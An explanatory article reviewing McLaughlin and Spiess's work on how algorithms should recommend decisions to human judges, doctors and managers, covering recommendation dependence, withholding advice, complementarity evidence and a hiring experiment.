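# McLaughlin and Spiess on designing algorithmic recommendations for human decision-makers

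## The problem, the authors and the basic terms

A judge who sets bail often sees a risk assessment before she rules. An algorithm compares the defendant with many past defendants and estimates the chance that this one will miss the court date or commit a new crime if released. The decision is still the judge's, and she can jail someone the algorithm rates as low risk or release someone it rates as high risk. Doctors who use decision-support software to order tests and managers who use pre-employment assessments to hire are in much the same position.

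The usual approach is to train the algorithm to predict the outcome as accurately as possible and then show the judge the result, as if the court were going to carry out the algorithm's output directly. Bryce McLaughlin of Boston College and Jann Spiess of Stanford University think this doesn't settle what the algorithm should recommend, because the judge makes the decision. They have written two main papers on the subject. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) ask what happens when a recommendation changes what the judge stands to lose. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) start from the fact that people follow some recommendations and ignore others, and they test the consequences in a hiring experiment.

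### Two decisions and two mistakes

Both papers reduce the problem to a choice between a safe decision, such as jailing the defendant or ordering the test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or skipping the test. The risky decision is right if the case turns out good, but does harm if it turns out bad.

Correct decisions cost nothing, but the judge can make two kinds of error. She can take the safe decision in a good case and jail someone who would have come back to court without incident, which costs $c_I$. Or she can take the risky decision in a bad case and release someone who goes on to commit a crime, which costs $c_{II}$.

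Suppose the judge puts the probability of a bad case at $p$. Releasing then costs $p \cdot c_{II}$ on average, and jailing costs $(1-p) \cdot c_I$. The two are equal at the cut-off

$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

and above it the safe decision is better. If a needless jailing costs 1 and a harmful release costs 3, the cut-off is 1/4, or 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk should go free, since release costs 0.6 on average and jail costs 0.8. At 30% the figures are 0.9 and 0.7, and the judge should jail.

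A judge who jails every defendant with a 30% risk of causing harm if released will needlessly jail about seven in ten of them. She is still making the right decision, given how much worse a harmful release is assumed to be than a needless jailing. How many needless jailings equal one harmful release is a value judgment that data can't settle, and the answer is an assumption in the model.

The same setup applies to hiring, where the risky decision is to hire. In the second paper's version, a good worker brings a benefit of 1 and any worker costs $c$, so the firm loses $1-c$ when it turns away a good applicant and $c$ when it hires a bad one. The cut-off for the chance that an applicant is bad is therefore $1-c$.

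The designer, such as a court system, hospital or firm, chooses the algorithm, and the decision-maker sees its recommendation and makes the final decision. The designer must fix a rule that turns the algorithm's data into recommendations before any case arrives. After that, the designer can influence the decision only through the recommendation. In the first paper, the designer and the decision-maker agree on $c_I$ and $c_{II}$. Their preferences differ only because the decision-maker feels an extra loss when she goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The second paper also allows for managers who have other goals, such as hiring people they get along with.

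### What each side knows

The judge and the algorithm each have private information, meaning relevant information that the other lacks. If they had the same information, there would be less reason to keep both. Both may have the defendant's sentencing history, but the judge also hears the defendant answer questions in court, and the algorithm draws on patterns across a database too large for any judge to remember.

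McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a deliberately artificial example. The judge has a number $H$ and the algorithm has a number $M$, independent of each other and each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A case is bad exactly when $H + M$ is at least 1. A judge who knows only $H$ should therefore put the chance of a bad case at $H$. With costs of 1 and 3, she releases when $H$ is at most 0.25, and her mistakes have an average cost of 0.375 per case. The algorithm deciding alone from $M$ would do equally well. A decision based on both numbers would never be wrong.

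A recommendation of "release" or "jail" cannot convey all of $M$, so the designer must choose the value of $M$ at which the recommendation switches. An algorithm that decided by itself should switch at $M = 0.25$. If the designer gives that rule to a judge who knows how it works and reasons perfectly, the judge's average loss falls from 0.375 to about 0.23.

Moving the switch to $M = 0.5$ makes the algorithm a much worse decision-maker. If its recommendations were carried out directly, the loss would be 0.5 per case, the same as from jailing everybody. Yet the judge's loss falls further, to about 0.19. She already knows $H$ and needs information about $M$, and a switch in the middle gives her more of it than a switch near the bottom. After "release" she frees everyone with $H$ up to 0.625, and after "jail" only those with $H$ up to 0.125.

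So even with an ideal judge, the best rule for making decisions differs from the best rule for giving advice. Real judges don't do this arithmetic, and most of McLaughlin and Spiess's work is about how to advise people whose responses depart from this ideal.

### Are people and algorithms better together?

The hope behind algorithmic recommendations is complementarity, meaning that a person using the algorithm decides better than either would alone. Helping a judge improve on her own record doesn't meet this standard if the algorithm would have done even better without her.

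Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace complementarity to differences in information, as in the courtroom, and differences in capability, where the human and the AI process the same information differently and so make different errors. Either kind of difference creates room for improvement, but when McLaughlin and Spiess began, people had a poor record of making use of it.

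Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, reviewed experiments on people working with AI systems, mostly ones that explain their output. In 53 experiments, researchers had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the assisted person did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess mistakenly cite this as 53 articles. The whole review covers only 29 articles, and Schemmer (2023), in *From Competition to Complementarity*, a dissertation that includes the review, counts 53 experiments. All 16 successes come from two articles, one on text and the other on guessing people's ages from photographs, so the evidence for complementarity in early 2021 was even weaker than "16 of 53" suggests. An easier test is whether people do better with the AI's help than without it, and they did in 59 of 63 experiments.

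A larger study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found the same split. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, that shortfall was 0.27.

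The average combines gains and losses. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which participants worked on several tasks through the same interface, each time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

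Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the algorithm at the task are also worse at telling when to overrule it, though their data can't confirm this. But in more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the courtroom.

Both reviews mostly cover older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for, read and code the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allow a comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35. The margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so the results don't show that the problem has grown, but there is no sign that more capable AI has removed it. If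 anything, a stronger AI is harder for the combination to beat.

The authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also left out simple predictive models, so a typical bail risk score would not have qualified. The 2024 study is still the closer match for the kind of algorithm McLaughlin and Spiess have in mind.

There are also successes, more of them than in 2021. In a test of stock-ordering decisions, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people who saw a language model's recommendation scored about 10% higher than the AI without a person or people without the language model, whichever did better. Everyone in that comparison, human or AI, also had the output of a standard optimization method. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which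 groups of medical professionals and AI models together did better than either kind alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out. That is good evidence that people and AI can do better together, but weaker evidence about a judge, who has no group to average over and must weigh the algorithm's view against her own.

The experiments by Hemmer and colleagues come closer to her situation. In one, an AI model estimated house prices from tables of data, and participants saw its estimate along with a photograph of the house that the model did not have. With that private information, people and model together did better than either alone. So complementarity is achievable when one person reads one recommendation, but it doesn't happen reliably, and the averages suggest that it usually doesn't happen.

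### The authors and their papers

McLaughlin is an assistant professor of business analytics at Boston College and works on decisions in medicine, criminal justice and social services. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2024 under Spiess, then worked at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Healthcare Analytics Lab. On his website he sums up his research by saying that the best way to use data to make decisions is not the best way to use it to help someone else make them.

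Spiess is an associate professor at Stanford's business school with a doctorate in economics from Harvard. According to his Stanford page, his research brings machine learning into econometrics, especially the study of cause and effect. That background shows in the second paper, which draws much of its method from the analysis of experiments where some people don't take the treatment they were offered.

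The first paper dates from August 2022. An extended abstract of an early version appeared in the proceedings of the 2023 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, and McLaughlin and Spiess replaced that version with a new text in January 2024. Jann Spiess's author page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists a further revision in October 2025. The second paper first appeared in January 2024, and its current version is from November 2026. The authors used two of Anthropic's Claude models to help edit that version and develop additional proofs.

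In a May 2025 Stanford University article, *Researchers develop AI approach with human decision-makers in mind*, Spiess calls the debate about AI "really misplaced" because it is all about whether the AI is better than the human. Spiess says the question should be "What are the complementary uses of AI?"

This goes a little too far. In the 2024 meta-analysis, whether the human or the algorithm was better alone was among the strongest predictors of whether combining them helped or hurt, so a hospital or a court has good reason to ask which is better. But Spiess is right that the answer doesn't tell the designer what to recommend. In the example with the two numbers, the judge and the algorithm were equally good, and her loss still depended on where the designer put the switch.

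## How a recommendation changes the decision-maker's incentives

So far the judge has used a recommendation only as information about the defendant. But if she releases someone against a "jail" recommendation and he goes on to rob a shop, she may be in more trouble than if there had been no recommendation. The 2022 model by McLaughlin and Spiess describes what a judge does when she anticipates this.

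### The model

The designer fixes the rule for recommendations before a case arrives. The judge and the algorithm share some facts about the case, such as the charge, and each also has private information. The algorithm recommends the safe or the risky decision. The judge works out the chance of a bad case from everything she knows, including the recommendation, and decides. The outcome becomes known after her decision.

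The designer's losses are the same as before, $c_I$ for a needless jailing and $c_{II}$ for a harmful release. The judge counts these too, but she adds an extra loss for a mistake against the recommendation:

- $\Delta_I$ if the algorithm recommended release and she needlessly jails
- $\Delta_{II}$ if the algorithm recommended jail and she releases someone who does harm

Going against the recommendation costs her nothing extra if she turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess call this recommendation dependence.

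Suppose the algorithm has recommended jail and the judge puts the chance of a bad case at $p$. Releasing now costs her $p(c_{II} + \Delta_{II})$ on average, and jailing still costs $(1-p)c_I$. The two are equal at

$$p^{\text{safe}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}$$

After a "release" recommendation it is jailing that carries the extra loss. It costs $(1-p)(c_I + \Delta_I)$, against $p \cdot c_{II}$ for releasing, so her cut-off becomes

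$$p^{\text{risky}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}$$

The first cut-off is below the original $p^*$ and the second is above it. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and $\Delta_{II}$ is 2, a "jail" recommendation lowers her cut-off from 50% to 25%. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 30% after accounting for the information in the recommendation, even though the designer would want him released.

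A recommendation improves the judge's estimate of the risk, but it also does harm by shifting the cut-off she compares that estimate with.

### Why a mistake against advice might cost more

One reason a recommendation changes incentives is that decision-makers may be blamed more for a bad outcome if they went against it. A doctor facing a malpractice suit has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice, which is harder if she skipped a test that the software recommended. A manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every assessment of the applicant was positive. The results in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a working paper on bail, are consistent with lenient recommendations shielding judges from blame when a release goes wrong.

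This kind of blame falls mostly on one type of error. If a judge jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but seldom leads to a lawsuit, and a rejected applicant can't show that he would have done the job well. So if blame is what matters, $\Delta_{II}$ should be large and $\Delta_I$ close to zero.

The other reason is psychological. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In their second paper, McLaughlin and Spiess describe their earlier model as a model of how such reference points affect people's use of algorithmic help.

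Here the reference point is the result the judge would have got by following the recommendation. If she follows it, she neither gains nor loses. If she goes against it and is right, she gains the cost of the mistake she avoided. If she goes against it and is wrong, she loses the cost of the mistake she made, and she feels that loss $\lambda$ times over, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Compared with someone who weighs gains and losses equally, she therefore suffers an extra $\lambda - 1$ times the cost:

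$$\Delta_I = (\lambda - 1)c_I \qquad \Delta_{II} = (\lambda - 1)c_{II}$$

With $\lambda = 3$ and costs of 1, both extra losses are 2. So loss aversion works in both directions, unlike blame, and this difference matters for the design.

### How much it costs

McLaughlin and Spiess return to their example with two numbers, in which the judge knows $H$, the algorithm knows $M$, and a case is bad when $H + M$ is at least 1. They show the effects in diagrams without calculating the losses, which are easy to work out and give an idea of which effects are large. To calculate them, we can set the cost of each mistake to 1, with $\Delta_I = 0$ and $\Delta_{II} = 2$.

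If the judge knows only that $M$ lies in a range of width $w$, there is a range of $H$, also of width $w$, in which she can't tell whether the case is good or bad. With a 50% cut-off, she switches from release to jail in the middle of that range, and her mistakes there add $w^2/4$ to her average loss over all cases. Without advice, $w$ is 1 and her average loss is 0.25. A recommendation that switches at $M = 0.5$ gives her two ranges of width 0.5, which reduces the total to 0.125.

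Recommendation dependence makes the decision-maker switch too early after a "jail" recommendation, a quarter of the way along the range instead of halfway. The loss from that range rises from $w^2/4$ to $5w^2/16$, and her total loss becomes 0.141.

The designer can respond by recommending jail less often. If the recommendation switches at $M = m$, the total loss is

$$\frac{m^2}{4} + \frac{5(1-m)^2}{16}$$

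which is lowest at $m = 5/9$, or about 0.556. The judge partly undoes the change. "Jail" now means a higher $M$ than before, and so does "release", so she becomes slightly stricter after both. She still releases more people overall, because she hears "jail" less often. But the loss only falls to 0.139.

Letting the algorithm withhold a recommendation helps much more. The best rule recommends release when $M$ is at most 0.357, recommends jail when it is above 0.714, and gives no recommendation in between. When the judge gets no recommendation, she knows that $M$ is in this middle range and feels no extra loss. Her loss falls to 0.089.

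| Average loss per case | No dependence | $\Delta_{II} = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Switch at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| Switch at 0.556 | 0.127 | 0.139 |
| Best rule with silence | 0.083 | 0.089 |

Most of the benefit of silence, though, comes from giving the judge more information about $M$ through a third message. This helps even without recommendation dependence, where the best rule with silence lowers the loss by 0.042 compared with the best rule without it. With dependence, it lowers the loss by 0.050, so only 0.008 of the reduction comes from sparing the judge a distorting recommendation.

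The results also depend on why the judge feels the extra loss. A loss-averse judge with $\lambda = 3$ has $\Delta_I = \Delta_{II} = 2$, so both recommendations distort her decisions equally. The best point to switch between them is then 0.5 again, so moving it does not reduce her loss. Withholding recommendations helps more, cutting her loss from 0.156 to 0.096.

If a harmful release carries a loss of 3, the same loss-averse judge has a $\Delta_{II}$ of 6 and a $\Delta_I$ of still only 2. The best switch is then at about 0.46, so the designer should recommend release slightly less often. This is because "release" moves her cut-off from 25% to 50%, which does more damage than "jail" does by moving it from 25% to 10%. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that loss aversion justifies concentrating on a large $\Delta_{II}$, but in this example that would mean using "jail" sparingly, which is the wrong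 direction. Choosing where to move the switch requires knowing quite a lot about the judge, and in these examples moving it brings little benefit.

### The best advice is still not the best decision

With costs of 1 and 3, a switch at $M = 0.5$ helped the ideal judge more than one at 0.25, where the algorithm should switch if it decided by itself. In fact 0.5 is the best switch for advising her, and the formula for her loss shows why. For any costs, a range of width $w$ costs her

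$$\frac{c_I c_{II}}{2(c_I + c_{II})} \, w^2$$

A higher $c_{II}$ multiplies the loss from both ranges by the same factor, so it doesn't affect where to divide them. The judge accounts for the costs herself when she picks her cut-off, so the recommendation only has to be as informative as possible about $M$, and two equal halves achieve that. The exact midpoint is specific to this example, but McLaughlin and Spiess use it to show that, in general, the two switches need not coincide.

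This depends heavily on the judge knowing where the switch is. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.5, but she reasonably assumes that the algorithm recommends the decision it would make itself. She then reads "release" as meaning that $M$ is below 0.25, and she releases too many people. Her loss is 0.266, so without an explanation the better rule does worse than the ordinary switch at 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.234. McLaughlin and Spiess mention this kind of misreading as a possible extension, but their results assume it doesn't happen.

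### When advice does harm

Some of the results hold for any distribution of cases. The larger the extra losses, the more often the judge follows the recommendation, and in the limit she goes against it only when she is certain. The designer's loss never falls as the extra losses rise, because they change her decision only in cases where her own information pointed the other way and she was right to act on it. This over-adherence is worst in uncertain cases, since a judge who is sure of the answer has no reason to fear a mistake.

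An ideal judge can always ignore useless advice, so advice can't hurt her, but it can hurt a judge with recommendation dependence. The proof considers a judge with very large extra losses and an algorithm that has much less information than she does.

For instance, suppose half of all cases are bad, every mistake carries a loss of 1, the judge assesses 90% of cases correctly and the algorithm 60%, and their errors are independent. Without the algorithm, she loses 0.10 per case on average. If the algorithm recommends jail and she thinks the defendant is harmless, there is a one in seven chance that he is a bad case, so she should release him. But if the extra loss is above 5 in both directions, she follows the algorithm in every case, including this one, and her average loss rises to 0.40. If the extra loss is 20, no rule that makes a recommendation in every case can bring her average loss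 below 0.40.

An extra loss of 5 is five times the actual cost of a mistake, so this harm requires both a very nervous judge and a poor algorithm. In the example with the two numbers, the judge and the algorithm are equally good and both mistakes cost 1. There, even unlimited dependence in both directions only brings her back to 0.25, her loss without advice. The danger is greatest where an institution gives an expert a weak tool and then audits her departures from it.

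The claim that over-adherence always hurts the designer also assumes that the designer and the judge agree on $c_I$ and $c_{II}$. Suppose the court thinks a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless jailing, and the judge thinks they are equally bad. The court then wants a cut-off of 25%, but the judge uses 50%. With $\Delta_{II} = 2$, fear of blame lowers her cut-off to 25% after a "jail" recommendation, which is what the court wanted. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that dependence on recommendations may improve decisions when the designer and the decision-maker disagree on these values. A court that suspects its judges of leniency might even welcome this dependence, though it would lose the benefit of some of what they know.

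In the main model, the designer ignores the judge's extra loss, but some designers might take it into account. For example, a hospital that cares about its doctors' fear of lawsuits as well as about its patients has a further reason not to issue recommendations that doctors will often want to overrule.

McLaughlin and Spiess's advice on moving the switch, to give the more distorting recommendation less often, has a narrower basis. They prove that the designer should recommend jail less as $\Delta_{II}$ rises and release less as $\Delta_I$ rises, but only for small extra losses, and they say that in unusual cases the best switch can move the other way. The proof also needs several assumptions:

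- Once the shared facts are known, the judge's private information and the algorithm's are independent.
- A single number can summarize each side's information, and a higher number always means a higher risk.
- The risk changes smoothly with both numbers.

The result also holds when the algorithm uses two cut-offs on its risk estimate and makes no recommendation for cases between them, but it covers only rules that divide cases by such cut-offs. More complicated rules might do better, but McLaughlin and Spiess exclude them because a judge would find them harder to understand.

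### Withholding a risk score

An algorithm can also show the judge a score, such as a 60% risk that the defendant will commit a new crime. If she reads the score correctly, a "jail" recommendation next to it adds no information and can only distort her decision, so the designer should leave it out.

But she may treat the score as a recommendation. If she reads any score above 50% as "jail", releasing someone with a 51% score exposes her to the extra loss. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding scores in the middle of the range. This is stranger than letting a two-message algorithm stay silent, because silence gave that judge a third message to learn from, while withholding a score only gives this judge less information.

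Their example has the same two numbers, but the chance of a bad case is now the average of $H$ and $M$. Each mistake counts as a loss of 1. Even someone who knew both numbers would sometimes be wrong, with an average loss of 0.333 per case. The judge's average loss is 0.375 when she decides on her own. With the full score and $\Delta_{II} = 2$, it is 0.354, because she jails everyone whose score is above 50%, even when her own information is reassuring.

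Now the designer withholds all scores between about 40% and 60%. The judge treats a missing score as 50%, the average of the scores it might have been, and feels no extra loss in those cases. Her loss falls to 0.340. The same change would slightly raise the loss of a judge without recommendation dependence, from 0.333 to 0.336.

Scores of 49% and 51% give the judge almost the same information, but she reacts to them very differently. Withholding them loses little information and stops her from jailing people because of a tiny difference.

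The argument for withholding middling scores assumes that the decision-maker treats some score as a sharp cutoff. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a judge whose extra loss grows gradually with the distance between the score and her decision. If the losses are symmetric, scores near 50% hardly distort her decisions, and in this example withholding scores in a band around 50% always makes things worse. So before a hospital hides its middling scores, it should find out whether doctors treat some number as a cutoff and how they interpret a missing score. If they take it as a sign of high risk, the benefit of hiding scores may disappear.

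### What the model leaves unexplained

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the algorithm can withhold a recommendation, and doing so adds no loss, the designer can always make the judge do at least as well as either she or the algorithm would alone. They compare two rules. The first is never to recommend anything, which leaves the judge's performance unchanged. The second is to recommend whatever the algorithm would decide by itself. A judge with recommendation dependence overrules that advice only when she has strong evidence against it, so her overrulings improve decisions on average. The designer can choose whichever rule does better.

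That is a guarantee against doing worse, which falls short of complementarity. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a more selective rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. Under this rule, the algorithm makes a recommendation only when it is confident that following it would improve on the judge's unassisted decision.

The second half of that proof doesn't fit the experiments well. It implies that a person who sees the algorithm's best decisions will never do worse than the algorithm, however much she fears blame. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. Recommendation dependence can't produce that result in a judge who reads the advice correctly and otherwise weighs errors as the designer does, because it makes her overrule the algorithm too rarely. The people in those experiments must often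 have overruled it when they shouldn't have.

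## Why the most accurate predictor is not the best assistant

In their second paper, McLaughlin and Spiess no longer assume a particular reason why people follow or overrule an algorithm. A manager may follow it out of fear of blame, trust it on some applicants and not on others, or be inconsistent. The designer needs to know which of the manager's decisions a recommendation would change, and whether those changes would be improvements.

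*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) had already argued for training AI systems to maximize the combined performance of human and AI, even if that makes the AI slightly less accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a question about cause and effect.

### Which decisions advice changes

In a drug trial, some patients who are offered the drug never take it. Economists call the offer an instrument, because it affects a patient's health only by changing whether she takes the drug. McLaughlin and Spiess treat recommendations the same way. A "hire" recommendation doesn't make an applicant better at the job, so it affects the outcome only by changing the manager's decision. This assumption would fail if, say, managers gave less training to people they had hired against the algorithm's advice.

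The manager's decision about the same applicant may depend on whether the software recommends "hire", recommends "not hire" or makes no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation can only push her toward the recommended action, so "hire" may turn a rejection into a hire but never a hire into a rejection. This rules out a manager who distrusts the software so much that she counts a "hire" recommendation against an applicant. The assumption is reasonable as long as the software isn't recommending bad applicants.

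Two variables describe her response to each applicant. Her active decision, $A$, is what she does when the algorithm is in use but gives no recommendation (1 for hiring, 0 for rejecting). Her compliance, $C$, is 1 if she would adopt a recommendation about this applicant and 0 if she would ignore it. Her compliance can vary from one applicant to the next.

Now suppose the algorithm recommends hiring applicants with characteristics $x$. This changes nothing for those she would have hired anyway, or for those she will reject whatever it recommends. If $\tau$ is the benefit of hiring an applicant instead of rejecting him, the gain from "hire" over silence is

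$$P(A=0,\,C=1 \mid x)\;\times\;E[\tau \mid A=0,\,C=1,\,x]$$

The first factor is how often the advice changes her decision, and the second is the average benefit when it does. A "not hire" recommendation can change her decision only on applicants she would otherwise have hired, and it helps by preventing bad hires.

The automation benchmark, the rule that would do best if the firm applied it directly, uses $E[\tau \mid x]$ instead. This averages over all applicants with these characteristics, including those for whom the advice can't change her decision. The two averages can have opposite signs, and then the more accurate recommendation makes her decisions worse.

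### When the benchmark is still best

Suppose the manager follows recommendations in a random 70% of cases. Switching the advice from "not hire" to "hire" then changes the result by 0.7 times the average effect of hiring over all applicants with those characteristics. So the benchmark picks the better of the two recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for sequences of decisions. If a person follows the algorithm's policy either throughout or not at all, the best policy to carry out is also the best one to recommend.

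Giving no recommendation might still be better than either recommendation if the manager can tell good applicants from bad ones among those who look the same to the algorithm. The benchmark also beats giving no recommendation if her own decisions about such applicants are no better than random. It suits people who know little that the algorithm doesn't and who follow its recommendations indiscriminately, but is much less suited to an expert, who uses her private information both to decide and to judge when to follow a recommendation.

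### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this online with 1,083 subjects, who each made 25 decisions about hypothetical applicants. They preregistered the design and their predictions in *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (2023). Subjects earned the most by hiring good applicants and rejecting bad ones, and hiring a bad applicant counted as much as rejecting a good one.

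The subject saw the role each applicant was applying for, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, labeled A to E. All ten Engineering applicants were good, as were six of the ten for Sales and two of the five for Communications. Someone who knew only the role should therefore hire the Engineering and Sales applicants and reject the Communications applicants, which is right for 19 of the 25, or 76%. Someone who knew only the personality type could also be right 76% of the time, by rejecting type A and hiring everyone else.

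Each type included two Engineering applicants, two for Sales and one for Communications. Subjects could see the make-up of the pool but not any individual applicant's type. The four algorithms gave this advice:

| Type | Sales | Communications | Predictive | Triage | Complementary | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | bad | not hire | not hire | not hire | not hire |
| B, C | good | bad | hire | none | hire | none |
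| D | good | good | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| E | bad | good | hire | hire | not hire | not hire |

The Predictive algorithm is the automation benchmark, so it recommends the decision that is right for most applicants of a type. Complementary does the same calculation without the Engineering applicants, because a sensible subject hires them whatever the algorithm recommends. Triage starts from Predictive's recommendations and withholds them where a subject who made good use of the applicant's role would decide better without them. Complementary Triage makes both changes.

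A control group received no advice. The last two columns below are calculated from the make-up of the pool. "Followed exactly" uses the control group's decisions wherever the algorithm gives no advice, and "perfect reasoning" is the score of a subject who made the best use of the role and the advice together.

| Correct decisions | Actual | Followed exactly | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
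| No advice | 69.5% | n/a | 76% |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 76% | 84% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 75% | 92% |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1% | 71% | 96% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 72% | 92% |

Subjects with Predictive did no better than the 76% that the algorithm could have achieved alone. The other three groups beat both that figure and the control group by statistically significant margins, which is complementarity. The best result came from an algorithm that, on its own, would have made worse decisions than Predictive.

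### Why Complementary came out ahead

Predictive and Complementary differ only on type E. Three of the five type-E applicants are good, so the accurate recommendation is "hire". But two of the five are Engineering applicants, both good, whom the subject should hire anyway. Only one of the remaining three is good, so "not hire" is the more useful advice. A subject who hired everyone for Engineering and otherwise followed the algorithm would get 88% right with Complementary and 84% with Predictive.

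The winning algorithm gave a recommendation for every applicant, although McDowell (2025), in *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes its recommendations as selective. The subjects chose which recommendations to follow, and McLaughlin and Spiess found that they chose fairly well, often correctly overruling the algorithm on Engineering applicants.

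Subjects were worse at deciding without help. In the control group, the share of applicants they hired for each role tended to be about the same as the share who were good. Each Sales applicant has a 60% chance of being good, so the best policy is to hire all of them, and hiring only 60% wastes much of what the subject knows. This gives Complementary an advantage over Triage, which leaves subjects to make their own decisions about types B and C.

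McLaughlin and Spiess had predicted that Complementary Triage would do best, as it would if people reasoned perfectly. It came 1.5 points behind Complementary, well within the margin of error, and they suspect that subjects found it too complicated. Guo and Spiess (2026) show in later theoretical work how large this problem can get. Their paper, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, studies algorithms that choose which facts about a case to show a person. A method that is ideal for people who draw conclusions from which facts were chosen can do arbitrarily badly with people who take the facts at face value.

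Understanding the algorithm mattered in the hiring experiment too. Of the 961 subjects who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. They did as well with Predictive as the 585 who got every question right, but only the 585 did better with the other three algorithms than with Predictive. McLaughlin and Spiess didn't assign understanding at random, so the 585 may simply have been more careful people. Still, the researchers had already screened out about 35% of the 1,675 people who started, for failing earlier questions about the task, and a firm can't screen its managers so easily.

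The task also favored the idea. The designers knew exactly what the subjects knew, and the Engineering applicants gave subjects an obvious reason to overrule the algorithm. A real manager's private information is rarely so clear-cut, and the designer usually doesn't know what it is.

### Learning from mistakes

A firm is more likely to have records of the decisions its managers made before it introduced an algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess ask what the firm can learn from these records, assuming for now that it knows how good every applicant was, including those it rejected.

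McLaughlin and Spiess propose looking for managers' mistakes. If managers rejected many applicants with certain characteristics who would have been good hires, the algorithm should recommend hiring such applicants. If managers hired many applicants with certain characteristics who turned out to be bad hires, it should recommend against hiring such applicants. Where mistakes are rare, it should make no recommendation, because advice could do more harm than good.

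How many mistakes are enough depends on whether people accept advice when they need it. McLaughlin and Spiess describe this with a number, $\kappa$. They assume that a person is at least $\kappa$ times as likely to comply when her unassisted decision was a mistake as when it was right. At $\kappa = 1$, compliance may be unrelated to mistakes. A high $\kappa$ means that she mostly accepts corrections she needs and ignores the others. "Hire" is then sure to help if the share of good applicants among those she rejected is at least

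$$\frac{c_{II}}{\kappa c_I + c_{II}}$$

where $c_I$ is the cost of rejecting a good applicant and $c_{II}$ the cost of hiring a bad one. With equal costs, this is one half at $\kappa = 1$ and one quarter at $\kappa = 3$. A similar threshold applies to "not hire", and if both recommendations pass, the algorithm gives the one with the larger guaranteed gain.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result under their assumptions. These include that people follow the advice at least sometimes when their own decision would be wrong, and that they decide no worse on average than before when they ignore the advice or get none. To use the rule, the firm only has to estimate how often managers hire applicants with given characteristics and how often each decision is a mistake.

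For type E, the best advice depends heavily on $\kappa$. Out of 1,000 such applicants, the control group would have hired about 670, of whom 241 were bad, and rejected 330, of whom 175 were good. Advice to hire can correct up to 175 mistakes and spoil up to 155 correct rejections, so it is worth giving once $\kappa$ reaches about 0.89. Advice not to hire can correct up to 241 mistakes but spoil up to 429 correct hires. It becomes the better choice only once $\kappa$ reaches about 4.1, or perhaps 3.7, since the published figures are rounded.

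A firm that expects little selectivity should therefore recommend hiring type E, and one that expects a lot should recommend against it. There was good reason to expect a lot in this experiment, because most of those 429 correct hires were for Engineering, where subjects had reason to ignore the advice. But the control group's data can't show how selective subjects would be, because nobody in that group received advice.

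At $\kappa = 1$, the method gives the triage rule, which would do best if people followed every recommendation and decided as they do unassisted when they got none. For the control group, this rule recommends "hire" for types B to E and nothing for type A. The Triage algorithm in the experiment gave different advice because its designers assumed that subjects would use the role perfectly when left alone. In fact, subjects rejected so many good applicants of types B and C that a rule based on their decisions recommends hiring both types.

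### Randomizing the advice

The direct way to learn how people respond to recommendations is to give them some. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes looking at outcomes in the cases where people follow the algorithm's recommendation, to see whether they follow it selectively and with good results. McLaughlin and Spiess propose trying out several recommendation rules at random. For each kind of applicant, the firm then adopts the recommendation that led to the best average outcome across all cases, whether or not the decision-maker followed it.

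This replaces guesses about $\kappa$ with data, but it needs another strong assumption, that people respond to a recommendation the same way whichever rule produced it. Otherwise, advice that worked under one rule may not work under another.

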